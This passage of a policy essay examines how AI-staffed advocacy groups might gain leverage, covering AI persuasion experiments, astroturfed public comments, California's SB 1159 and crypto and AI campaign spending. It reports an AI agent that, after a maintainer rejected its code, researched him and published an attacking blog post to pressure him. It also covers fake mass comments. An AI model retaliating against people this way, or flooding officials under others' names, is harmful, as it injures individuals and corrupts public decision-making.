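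The trials tested leaflets and messages that most people received privately, while radio listeners all hear a broadcast at once and know that their neighbours heard it too. Evidence from Benin supports this explanation: in *When Does Information Influence Voters?*, Adida and colleagues (2020) found that good news about a politician won votes only when the team stressed why it mattered and spread it widely within the community. A website that each visitor reads alone, like the one counting refusals, resembles the leaflets more than the radio. An AI-staffed organization that wants to reach voters would do better to get its findings onto a radio station they already listen to.

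### Persuasion by AI

Unlike leaflets, AI systems can answer each reader's objections. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models changed opinions, mainly by giving people a lot of information. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by as much as 27 percent. Tailoring the message to the individual had a smaller effect. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so an organization that selected its agents for persuasiveness could ruin its reputation for accuracy.

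Conversations can also affect opinions about candidates. Lin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the typical effect of campaign advertisements in the previous two elections. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were about 10 points. The experiments measured survey answers, and the Brazilian trial is a reason not to treat these effects as changes in votes.

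In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour directly by having AI models ask nearly 15,000 people to do things such as sign real petitions or donate to charity. The models raised petition signing by about 20 percentage points. But the attempts that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so an opinion survey may be a poor guide to what an AI campaign can get people to do.

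This is the best evidence so far that an organization could recruit outsiders to act without having any members. But signing an online petition takes seconds, so an official may give it little weight. None of these experiments shows that a chatbot can get someone to strike or protest outside an office. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas an advocacy group would first have to find people willing to spend several minutes arguing with its chatbot.

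### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent tried to change a decision by attacking the person who had made it. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up agents to work with little supervision. It proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteer maintainers, rejected the change. Matplotlib required a human to be involved in new contributions, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn from.

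The agent researched Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy and of rejecting the code because he felt threatened. It wrote that he wanted to "protect his little fiefdom", according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*. The agent then linked to the post in the project's public discussion and told Shambaugh that his "prejudice" was hurting Matplotlib (Willison, 2026).

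The project did not accept the code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer, Shambaugh, says he and his colleagues later decided that the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they would not have merged it anyway. The agent published an apology but continued to submit code to other projects.

The attack did persuade some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. This is an informal count by the target of the attack, but it suggests that the agent completed the first part of the chain despite making some false claims. Those readers had no power over Matplotlib. The agent might have done better against someone whose employer worried about bad press, even without being right.

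The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication, and to have given the agent only short replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but none to harass anyone. The operator left the agent running for six days after the post and did not explain why.

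Outsiders cannot confirm this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an agent. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself but noted that a person could easily prompt one to do it. The agent's account was no longer active by the time of Shambaugh's last post on the case.

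An advocacy organization could produce such attacks in bulk, and some officials might give in to make them stop. But this leverage would work equally well against officials who have obeyed the law. It would also be legally risky, because in many places it is a crime to demand something from a person by threatening to expose damaging secrets. Threatening to publish an agency's refusals unless it gives reasons is ordinary advocacy, but threatening to reveal its director's affair is closer to blackmail.

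False accusations can also lead to a defamation suit against the organization or the people running it. In the United States, a public official has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, a test that is hard to apply to a text no human read. Private individuals usually need to prove only carelessness, and publishing unchecked accusations looks careless. After ChatGPT falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), partly because the person who read the accusation had seen warnings about errors and did not believe it. An organization that presents its findings as fact would struggle to use that defence.

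### Findings without an accountable author

The technology site Ars Technica covered the Matplotlib case in an article that contained invented quotations from Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Shambaugh argues that journalism, law and hiring all rest on the assumption that someone can trace an action to a person and hold that person responsible, and that untraceable agents undermine this assumption.

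An editor has practical reasons to share his concern. A reporter who receives a finding from a known researcher can call to ask how the count works and find out who disagrees. An AI agent can answer the same questions, perhaps faster and in more detail, but it has no career to lose if the answers are wrong, so the editor would want the name of someone who has.

American courts also require the party offering evidence to show that it is what they say it is, usually through a witness who can be questioned under oath. An AI agent cannot be that witness. In August 2025, federal rule-makers published for comment a draft rule that would hold machine-generated evidence presented without an expert to the reliability standard that applies to experts. Existing rules let a party summarize records too long to examine in court, as long as the other side can see the originals. A count of unexplained refusals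 fits that rule well, but a person would normally have to vouch for the method.

The public's reaction is harder to predict. *Or They Could Just Not Use It?* (Toff and Simon, 2023) found that Americans trusted news less when a label said AI had generated it, though they did not judge the articles less accurate. Listing an article's sources removed most of the loss of trust. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested policy messages on about 1,600 Americans. People believed the labels, but the labeled messages persuaded them as much as unlabeled ones. Readers may therefore accept an argument from a source even if they would not trust it on facts they cannot check.

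Evidence that others can check reduces the need to trust the author. The benefits group could publish a link to every refusal it counted, an archived copy of each with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change, and the exact rule it used to decide what counts as a reason. It could have people check a random sample by hand and report the error rate. It could give the agency a week to object before publishing, and keep a public list of corrections. A sceptical newspaper could have its own AI agents repeat the count overnight, which would once have taken a reporter months.

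If the group monitored 50 agencies and publicized only the worst one, readers might think that agency was typical, even if the count was accurate. The group should therefore announce in advance what it will count and publish the good results too. Benefits decisions also contain medical details, and reposting them carelessly would violate the rights of the people the group meant to help.

Open evidence works less well for abuses that leave no public record. When a prisoner reports a beating, others cannot rerun an analysis to confirm it. Someone has to win the prisoner's trust, judge the account and protect the prisoner's identity, and the public then has to trust that person. Photographs and videos used to help in such cases, but AI now makes them easy to fake. The Berkeley Protocol is a set of standards for online investigations that the UN human rights office published with the University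 of California, Berkeley. Under these standards, investigators should record where each item came from and everything that happened to it afterwards. AI agents can keep those records, although they cannot visit the prison.

A target that dislikes a monitor's findings may also cut off the monitor's data. In 2019 France made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use the names of judges in published rulings to analyse or predict their behaviour. Our benefits agency could respond to the nightly count by ceasing to publish its decisions. The group could sue for the records, but the count would stop while the case went on.

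## Letters and public comments to officials

An advocacy group can also write to the officials who make the rules. Legislators or their staff read the mail, and American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and accept written comments before adopting it. A letter cannot remove an official from office, but it can show that people care about an issue and may act on it later, or supply a fact or argument the official had missed. Because AI agents can write such letters for almost nothing, receiving many of them no longer shows that many people care.

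### What a letter tells an official

Most people who care little about a rule will not spend an evening writing about it, so a letter is evidence that its writer cares. Acts that convey information in this way, including street protest, are called costly signals.

*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann 1993) models how a political leader should read such signals. Each citizen has some private information about a policy and decides whether to take political action, which takes time, effort or money. Extremists act whatever their information, because they want to push the leader their way. People who are nearly indifferent stay home. The leader learns only from moderates who care enough to act but would have stayed home if their information had been different. The leader therefore subtracts the estimated number of extremists from the turnout and changes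 policy only if the estimated number of active moderates passes a threshold.

An organization that sends letters regardless of what the public thinks resembles one of Lohmann's extremists. A leader who recognizes its letters will discount them, so it gains from sending them in bulk only if they seem to come from other people. Presenting a paid or automated campaign as spontaneous public opinion is called astroturfing.

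Invented figures can illustrate how astroturfing affects the value of mail. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the public opposes a rule. If it does, 8 percent of constituents will write to object, and if it does not, 1 percent will. If the official picks a constituent at random and finds that this person wrote to object, the chance that the public opposes the rule rises to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.01), or 89 percent.

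Now suppose a sponsor sends letters in the names of half of all constituents, whatever they think. If the public opposes the rule, the official receives letters from that half and from 8 percent of the rest, or 54 percent of constituents in total. If the public does not oppose it, the total is 50.5 percent. Because these totals are so close, a letter is now almost no evidence of public opposition.

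| Who sends the letters | Share with a letter if the public opposes the rule | Share if it does not | Official's belief in opposition after finding a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who care enough to write unaided | 8% | 1% | 89% |
| People who write with AI help | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| People who write unaided, plus a sponsor using half of all names | 54% | 50.5% | 52% |

The middle row involves no deception. AI has made writing so easy that many people with mild opinions also send letters. Their letters are still some evidence of how many people object, but weaker evidence of how many will remember the rule at the next election.

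An official who knew exactly how many names the sponsor had used could subtract them, but sponsors do not disclose the number. In a district of 10,000 people, 5,216 letters would arrive if the public opposed the rule and the sponsor had used 4,800 names. If the public did not oppose it and the sponsor had used 5,200 names, 5,248 would arrive. The official could not tell these situations apart from the totals. An official who did not suspect a sponsor would be worse off, because more than 5,000 letters would look like overwhelming opposition.

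### An early experiment on legislators

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would treat AI-written emails as real. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, produced hundreds more from these examples. Kreps and Kriner say in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that they sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 legislators.

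Legislators answered 17.3 percent of emails written by students and 15.4 percent of those written by GPT-3, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023). Response rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, legislators answered the AI emails less often, by at most about four percentage points.

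Some legislators later explained that they had spotted fakes by the lack of local details and, in very small districts, by unfamiliar names. One email came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father. Current models seldom make such mistakes, and an AI agent can look up a district's schools and roads before it writes, so these clues are much less useful now.

The experiment measured replies, which don't show whether a letter affected a legislator's vote, since an aide can send a standard answer to a letter the legislator never sees. The students were also not writing as real constituents, so the small gap in reply rates shows only that GPT-3 was nearly as good as they were at imitating constituents.

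### The South Coast air district

In the best-known recent case, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 in June 2025 to reject two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set sales targets for zero-emission models, rising from 30 percent in 2027 to 90 percent in 2036. Manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district's staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

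Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation, used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, a gas utility that opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

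The emails made the district's staff suspicious. One thanked the executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several came from the same CiviClick address under different names. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and heard back from five. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a republished Fast Company article, adds that a Sierra Club campaigner reached four more people on the list, all of whom denied writing.

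These seven denials are good evidence that some names were used without their owners' knowledge, but they do not show how many. Even if the district's five replies were a random sample, the share of false letters could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They were not a random sample, because 167 people did not answer. People who had never written may have been more likely to reply, because they wanted to say so, or less likely, because they took the inquiry for a scam. The Sierra Club also supported the rules, so its campaigner was not a neutral investigator.

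CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, about 4 percent of them agreed to send a message. The company sells AI tools that ask users about an issue and tailor an email to their answers, but Clevinger told Takemura that it had not used them in this campaign. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district did not conclusively determine whether AI had written the emails. Any fraud may not have involved AI, since it isn't needed to put other people's names on a letter.

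It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink credited CiviClick with "the ultimate difference", though in a sponsored article about his own campaign. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), by a supporter of the rules who watched the meeting, reports that many board members mentioned concerned citizens when explaining their votes, and that one said some constituents were ready to run him out of town.

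The board was also under other pressure. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* describes a coalition, including SoCalGas, that had persuaded officials in dozens of cities to oppose the rules. More than 200 people testified for and against them. The US attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the board penalized gas appliances, and members who opposed the rules cited the cost to households. Two of those seven members would have had to switch sides for the rules to pass. An AI-staffed organization without members could send as many emails as CiviClick, but it would not have a utility, officials in dozens of cities and a federal prosecutor seeking the same outcome.

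### California's response

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the South Coast campaign and another in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Sierra Club says in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* that a platform called Speak4 delivered emails to Bay Area air regulators, including at least ten sent in the names of people who had not consented. Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation of the South Coast campaign had begun.

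The state legislature moved faster, passing SB 1159, by state senator Christopher Cabaldon, without a vote against. The governor signed it on September 30. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" for the purposes of several laws on public records, meetings and rulemaking. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a human contacted an agency. People may still use AI to prepare their own comments, as long as they do not send far more than a person ordinarily would.

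Corporations remain "persons" under several of these laws, so a nonprofit with AI staff can presumably still comment and request records in its own name. But the exception for AI help mentions only natural persons, so an agency could argue that it does not protect a nonprofit whose agents file hundreds of requests a week. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis of the bill, notes that no agency treated AI systems as people anyway, so the effect of the new definitions is uncertain.

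The ban on impersonation is clearer, but it covers only impersonation that uses AI. If Clevinger is right that his company used no AI, the ban would not have applied to the South Coast emails, even if every signature had been false. Prosecutors would have needed another law, such as one on fraud or identity theft. California's older law on undisclosed bots would not have helped much, because it covers only attempts to sell something or influence an election.

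### Checking that commenters are real

An agency that doubts the comments it receives are genuine can ask for proof of identity. The South Coast district has considered a secure comment portal and human verification for every submission. Planners interviewed by Planning Magazine prefer lighter checks, such as asking commenters for their ZIP code or their stake in the issue. Honest people could answer these questions easily, but an AI agent could answer them too. One of the planners also suggests letting people comment anonymously once the agency has confirmed who they are.

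Strict checks can restore a letter's value as evidence. In the invented example, suppose a check stops every fake letter but also discourages half the honest writers. The official would receive letters from 4 percent of constituents if the public opposed the rule and 0.5 percent if it did not, so a letter would again raise the official's belief that the public opposes the rule to 89 percent. But the official would hear from half as many people, and the check would probably discourage some groups more than others. For example, a tenant who wants to complain about a city inspector has more reason to fear giving a name than a developer does.

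Californians can comment at local meetings under an alias. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed SB 1159, arguing in part that officials could not reliably identify AI use without questioning people about how they wrote their comments. They also worried that an agency might declare an unwelcome requester to be an AI and ignore the request.

Software that looks for AI-written text avoids such questioning but makes mistakes. In 2023 Kreps and Kriner cited detectors with close to 90 percent accuracy. If such a detector wrongly flagged one honest comment in ten, it would flag 2,000 out of 20,000 honest comments. Even an accurate detector would flag a complaint that a disabled person dictated to a chatbot, while passing a letter that a consultant typed and sent under a stranger's name. SB 1159 lets agencies use detection tools that another state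 law requires large AI companies to provide, but the committee's analysis describes those tools as covering images, audio and video, so they may not help with emailed letters.

Officials can also give more weight to people who come in person. Kriner expected legislators to rely more on district polls and town meetings as fake mail increased. But online comments made it easier for people with disabilities, shift jobs or children at home to take part, and these people would lose influence if officials listened mainly to those who attend. Attendance can also mislead officials. In 2017 and 2018, a contractor working on a campaign by the utility Entergy for a gas plant in New Orleans paid actors to attend public hearings, and some of them spoke. The city council fined Entergy $5 million but let it build the plant.

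### How long the advantage lasts

Automation might help groups without members only briefly. They could gain influence while officials still treat a large volume of letters as evidence of public support, then lose it once officials start to discount bulk mail and look for proof of human effort. A union that can fill a hearing room would then have more influence than before.

Officials have been slow to make this adjustment. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. QOSHE reports that about 18 million were fake. One college student who supported the rules generated seven million of them, while a campaign against the rules produced more than eight million. The deception was crude, since only 6 percent of the comments were unique. Eight years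 later the South Coast board still had no reliable way to check who had written to it.

A sponsor may also keep what it won after others discover its methods, even if the same methods would not work again. The Los Angeles Times published its findings eight months after the South Coast vote, and a month later the district still had no timetable for returning to the rules.

Awareness of fake and AI-generated messages to officials is spreading. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that some agencies were considering systems to screen out possibly AI-generated comments, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Two county commissioners in North Carolina discovered that emails supporting a gas pipeline were suspicious when they replied to the supposed senders. In August, SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reported that apparently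 fake messages against renewable energy had reached officials in several parts of the country. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) ask how people's attitudes and behaviour change when they know that AI may have drafted a message.

There is less evidence that provable effort, such as attending a hearing, will become more valuable. The South Coast hearing drew more than 200 speakers on both sides, so it does not show how much the board valued attendance. Officials who stop trusting their mail might turn to opinion polls, which need no organized group, or to lobbyists they already know. Relying on familiar lobbyists would help the established staff-run groups that Skocpol describes, whether or not they have members, and put a new AI-staffed organization at a disadvantage.

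A sponsor that floods officials with letters gets the whole benefit of its campaign, while everyone who writes to officials, including honest writers, shares the loss of trust. An AI-staffed group can sign its letters and limit how many it sends, but it cannot make others do the same. It would have trouble persuading an official that its supporters' letters were real unless those supporters were willing to confirm them by phone.

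### Comments that count for their reasons

A comment can have legal force regardless of how many people signed it. Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, agencies must consider comments on most proposed rules and respond to the significant ones. A court can block a rule if the agency ignored an important objection. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), an appeals court refused to apply a food safety rule to smoked whitefish, partly because the Food and Drug Administration had never answered a comment saying that the required heating would ruin the product. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put an air pollution plan on hold because the EPA had probably failed to answer a concern about what would happen if some states dropped out.

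A large number of comments does not create the same obligation. The EPA received more than 300,000 comments on its proposal to repeal the endangerment finding, its 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health. Bloomberg Government's *Comment Deluge Shows Opposition to Nixing Endangerment Finding* (2025) describes widespread objections from advocates and state officials, but the agency repealed the finding in February 2026. Legal Planet reports that the agency dropped most of its proposed attack on climate science and relied on legal arguments instead. The timing does not prove that the comments caused this change, but detailed scientific criticism would have made the scientific arguments harder to defend in court.

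Agencies' own use of AI may lead them to focus even more on the reasons given in comments. PNNL's *CommentNEPA* (2025) presents AI agents that the US national laboratory built to sort comments on environmental reviews. It estimates that staff need about five minutes for each comment, so 20,000 would take one person more than 1,600 hours. PNNL counts a passage as a comment only if it expresses a distinct idea and includes relevant context and a request. Under that definition, ten thousand copies of "I oppose this project" contain no comments for an expert to review.

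Other agencies still use AI to measure support. According to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies commenters as for, against or neutral, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to detect sentiment. Measuring support this way could bring back the incentive to send comments in bulk. It also creates a legal problem, because agencies must be able to explain their decisions and usually cannot trace how such a system reached its conclusion.

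AI agents are well suited to finding good objections. They can compare a proposed rule with thousands of pages of evidence, check the cost estimates and look for cases the agency overlooked. A British service called Objector already does something similar for people who oppose building projects near their homes. It scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objection and drafts a letter. An AI-staffed nonprofit with no members could file one strong comment under its own name.

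This leverage is limited. An agency has to answer a serious objection but does not have to accept it, and if it loses in court it can often adopt the same rule again with a better explanation. A court will review the rule only if someone with standing sues. That person need not have written the comment, because federal courts generally consider an objection if anyone raised it with the agency in time. A good argument can also persuade legislators, but they have no duty to answer it, so nobody can sue them for ignoring it.

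AI agents could also overload the comment process by submitting thousands of different objections, each just plausible enough to need an answer. This would delay rules that protect rights as easily as rules that weaken them, and courts might respond by expecting agencies to answer fewer comments.

Suppose our benefits agency proposes to replace written reasons with a one-line notice, in a state whose rulemaking law resembles the federal one. The agents could file a single comment showing how often applicants who received reasons used them to win an appeal, with links to every published decision the agents counted. If the agency adopted the change without addressing those figures, an applicant who received the one-line notice could ask a court to strike down the change.

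## Votes, campaign money and strikes

Votes, campaign money and labour give people leverage because officials and employers need them. A governor who loses an election is out of office, and an agency whose caseworkers walk out stops processing claims. Losing a court case over a rule is usually less serious, since the agency's director can keep the job. AI agents have no votes, own no money unless someone gives it to them or lets them earn it, and rarely do work that the target of a campaign depends on. An AI-staffed organization would therefore have to get votes, money and labour from elsewhere.

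### How many votes a group can move

A group's electoral weight depends on how many people it reaches in a district, how many of them vote, how many take its advice and how close the race is. A rough estimate of its effect on the margin between two candidates is:

**2 × N × t × f**

Here N is the number of people the group reaches, t is the share who vote, and f is the share of those voters who switch candidates because of the group. Each switch counts twice because it takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. The figures below are invented.

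| Group | People reached | Share who vote | Share who switch | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large union whose members mostly make up their own minds | 20,000 | 70% | 5% | 1,400 votes |
| Small church whose members often follow its advice | 3,000 | 80% | 40% | 1,920 votes |
| Memberless organization messaging strangers | 200,000 | 60% | 0.2% | 480 votes |

The union or the church could change the result of a race decided by 1,000 votes, and none of the three could change the result of one decided by 10,000. But incumbents don't know the margin in advance, so an incumbent who expects a close race may try to please even a small group.

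### Whether unions and churches move votes

American union members are more likely than other workers to vote and to support the Democrats. *The Varied Voice of Labor* (Hertel-Fernandez, Kiefel and Yan, 2025) reports a survey of 3,000 workers conducted after the 2024 presidential election. Among union members, 56 percent had voted for Kamala Harris and 8 percent had not voted, compared with 48 percent and 12 percent of non-union workers. Support for Harris ranged from 33 percent in the Teamsters, whose members include many truck drivers, to 77 percent in the largest teachers' union.

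The survey cannot show that unions caused any of this, because people who join unions may already differ from those who do not. In *What Do Unions Do ... to Voting?* (Freeman 2003), union members were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote, but most of that gap came from socioeconomic differences. *The Minimal Effects of Union Membership on Political Behavior* (Yan 2025) used 14 panel surveys, which follow the same people over time, with 49,638 respondents between 1956 and 2022. It found no evidence that joining a union substantially changed people's attitudes or made them more politically active.

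One reason may be that many unions do not ask their members to take political action. In the post-election survey, 56 percent of members said their local union had not asked them to do anything political in the past year. Only 12 percent named their union as their most trusted source of information about the economy.

Unions still seem to affect elections. In *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box*, Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson (2018) studied right-to-work laws, which let workers in a unionized business stop paying the union. They compared neighbouring counties across state borders where only one of the two states had passed such a law. After the law passed, the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 3.5 percentage points and turnout fell by about 2 points, relative to the county next door. States that pass these laws may also adopt other conservative policies,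 but the results held up when Feigenbaum and colleagues controlled for several, including strict voter identification laws.

These findings are compatible with Yan's if unions influence elections mainly by paying for campaigns and contacting voters, including non-members. After right-to-work laws passed, unions supplied a smaller share of campaign contributions, and fewer non-professional workers reported being contacted about voting. *Do Unions Shape Political Ideologies at Work?* (Matzat and Schmeißer, 2023) compares workplaces where employees voted for a union with workplaces where they voted against one. A union victory shifted the balance of campaign contributions towards Democrats by 12 percentage points among workers and by 20 points among managers, who were not in the union. Few people donate to campaigns, though, so this is weak evidence of how most workers vote.

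Some churches can direct votes much more reliably. Iglesia ni Cristo, a Philippine church with about 1.37 million members of voting age, endorses candidates for every office from president to town councillor and expects its members to vote for them. PoliSciData's *How INC Gets Members to 'Vote as One'* summarizes a study that compared endorsed candidates with others across municipalities with larger and smaller shares of church voters. The study found that endorsements had a very large effect on the vote. Few churches have this much control. In *Church Influence on Voting Behavior*, Smith (2019) found that clergy in Brazil affect turnout and vote choice, but far from automatically, and that they influence religious conservatives more than others. American pastors mostly do not try to direct votes. In a survey reported in The Christian Post's *93% of Protestant pastors don’t plan to endorse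 candidates from the pulpit* (2026), they said they would not endorse candidates even if their churches faced no legal consequences.

Membership alone therefore doesn't guarantee votes. But members may listen to their organization, and some will knock on doors. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that visits in person raised turnout considerably, mail raised it slightly, and calls from a commercial phone bank had no effect. AI agents can't visit people at home. They can write the mail and make the calls, although US rules generally require a person's consent before anyone calls their mobile phone with an AI-generated voice.

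AI agents may be better than phone banks at changing minds once a conversation starts. The chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested changed people's stated preferences, but nobody has shown how many votes this would produce in a real campaign. Voters persuaded this way would have no continuing tie to the organization, so it could not credibly promise a legislator their support in the next election. The organization could hire canvassers instead, but it would need money to pay them.

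### Campaign money without members

Campaign spending is the best evidence that an organization without members can have leverage over politicians. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It needs donors, a treasurer and people to buy advertising, and AI agents could do much of the staff work.

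The cryptocurrency industry showed in 2024 how campaign money could provide leverage without members. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, and two allied committees used a large fund to reward friendly candidates in both parties and attack unfriendly ones. Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* (2024) found that crypto super PACs had raised more than $102 million by May of that year, over half of it directly from companies, mainly the crypto firms Coinbase and Ripple.

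Fairshake began with a $10 million campaign against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California who had voted against bills the crypto industry wanted. She lost in the primary. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto’s political money cannon still has millions to deploy* (2024), Fairshake's advertisements almost never mentioned crypto. They attacked Porter's integrity and praised other candidates for their families or their views on energy. The industry only needed a message that might hurt or help a candidate, so it did not have to find voters who cared about crypto or persuade others to care.

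Its largest target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's banking committee. Common Dreams (2024) reported that one of the allied committees spent about $40.1 million supporting his opponent. Brown lost, and Fairshake announced that he would be leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts" (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The industry had sought a law on digital currencies, the GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025 with votes from both parties.

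The industry may have received too much credit. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by about eleven, so he might have lost anyway. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* reports that the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC also spent money in all 29 races that Fairshake's main committee targeted. President Trump also supported the GENIUS Act. But a threat can work even if the money did not decide an earlier race. Legislators only have to believe that a vote against the industry might bring $10 million in hostile advertising, and that avoiding the risk would do them little political harm because few constituents care about the issue.

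### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterm elections were a harder test. Crypto and AI super PACs spent about $250 million on them. White reports that Fairshake started with $64 million left over from the previous election and raised another $129 million, so legislators knew well in advance that it could afford to attack them.

Fairshake said afterwards that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million supported candidates who lost. Brown won a special election to return to the Senate even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him.

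Two rival networks spent most of the AI industry's campaign money. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, began with about $100 million. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

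| Race | Who spent the money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | Crypto: $64 million against Sherrod Brown | Brown won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Crypto: $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent | Osborn lost |
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: over $4 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
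| Colorado's 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

Bores was an obvious target because he had co-written New York's AI safety law. It is unclear how much of a success his defeat was for Leading the Future, since his own side had far more money and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Other legislators may have learned more from the primary about how expensive a fight with the industry could be than about who would win it.

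The industry also met a backlash. In South Carolina the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the same day. Before the election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance experts told him that the committees had realized how unpopular AI had become. Sponsors can avoid mentioning an unpopular cause by running advertisements about other issues, but opponents can still tell voters who paid for them.

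These losses do not prove that the money had no effect. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and many of the candidates the industries supported in close races were Republicans who might have lost by more without the help. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White 2026) reports that the crypto and AI committees spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side in twelve competitive races. Committees spend the most where they fear losing, which makes their record in close races look worse.

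Campaign money seems to work better in primaries than in general elections. Crypto committees spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and about $31 million of it went to the winning side. This is consistent with a 2018 analysis in which the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments. They estimated that campaign contact and advertising have no effect, on average, on which candidate people choose in a general election, but found persuasion more often in primaries, where voters cannot simply follow their party. A group with limited funds would therefore do better to threaten a legislator in a primary.

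### Who would pay for a rights group

Crypto companies paid for Fairshake because favourable laws could earn them far more than they spent. People whose rights a government violates often have little money, and people who have money may have no interest in the matter. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports more than $180 million in election-related donations from a very small group of AI companies, executives and investors. The disabled people our benefits agency turned down could not raise anything close to that amount.

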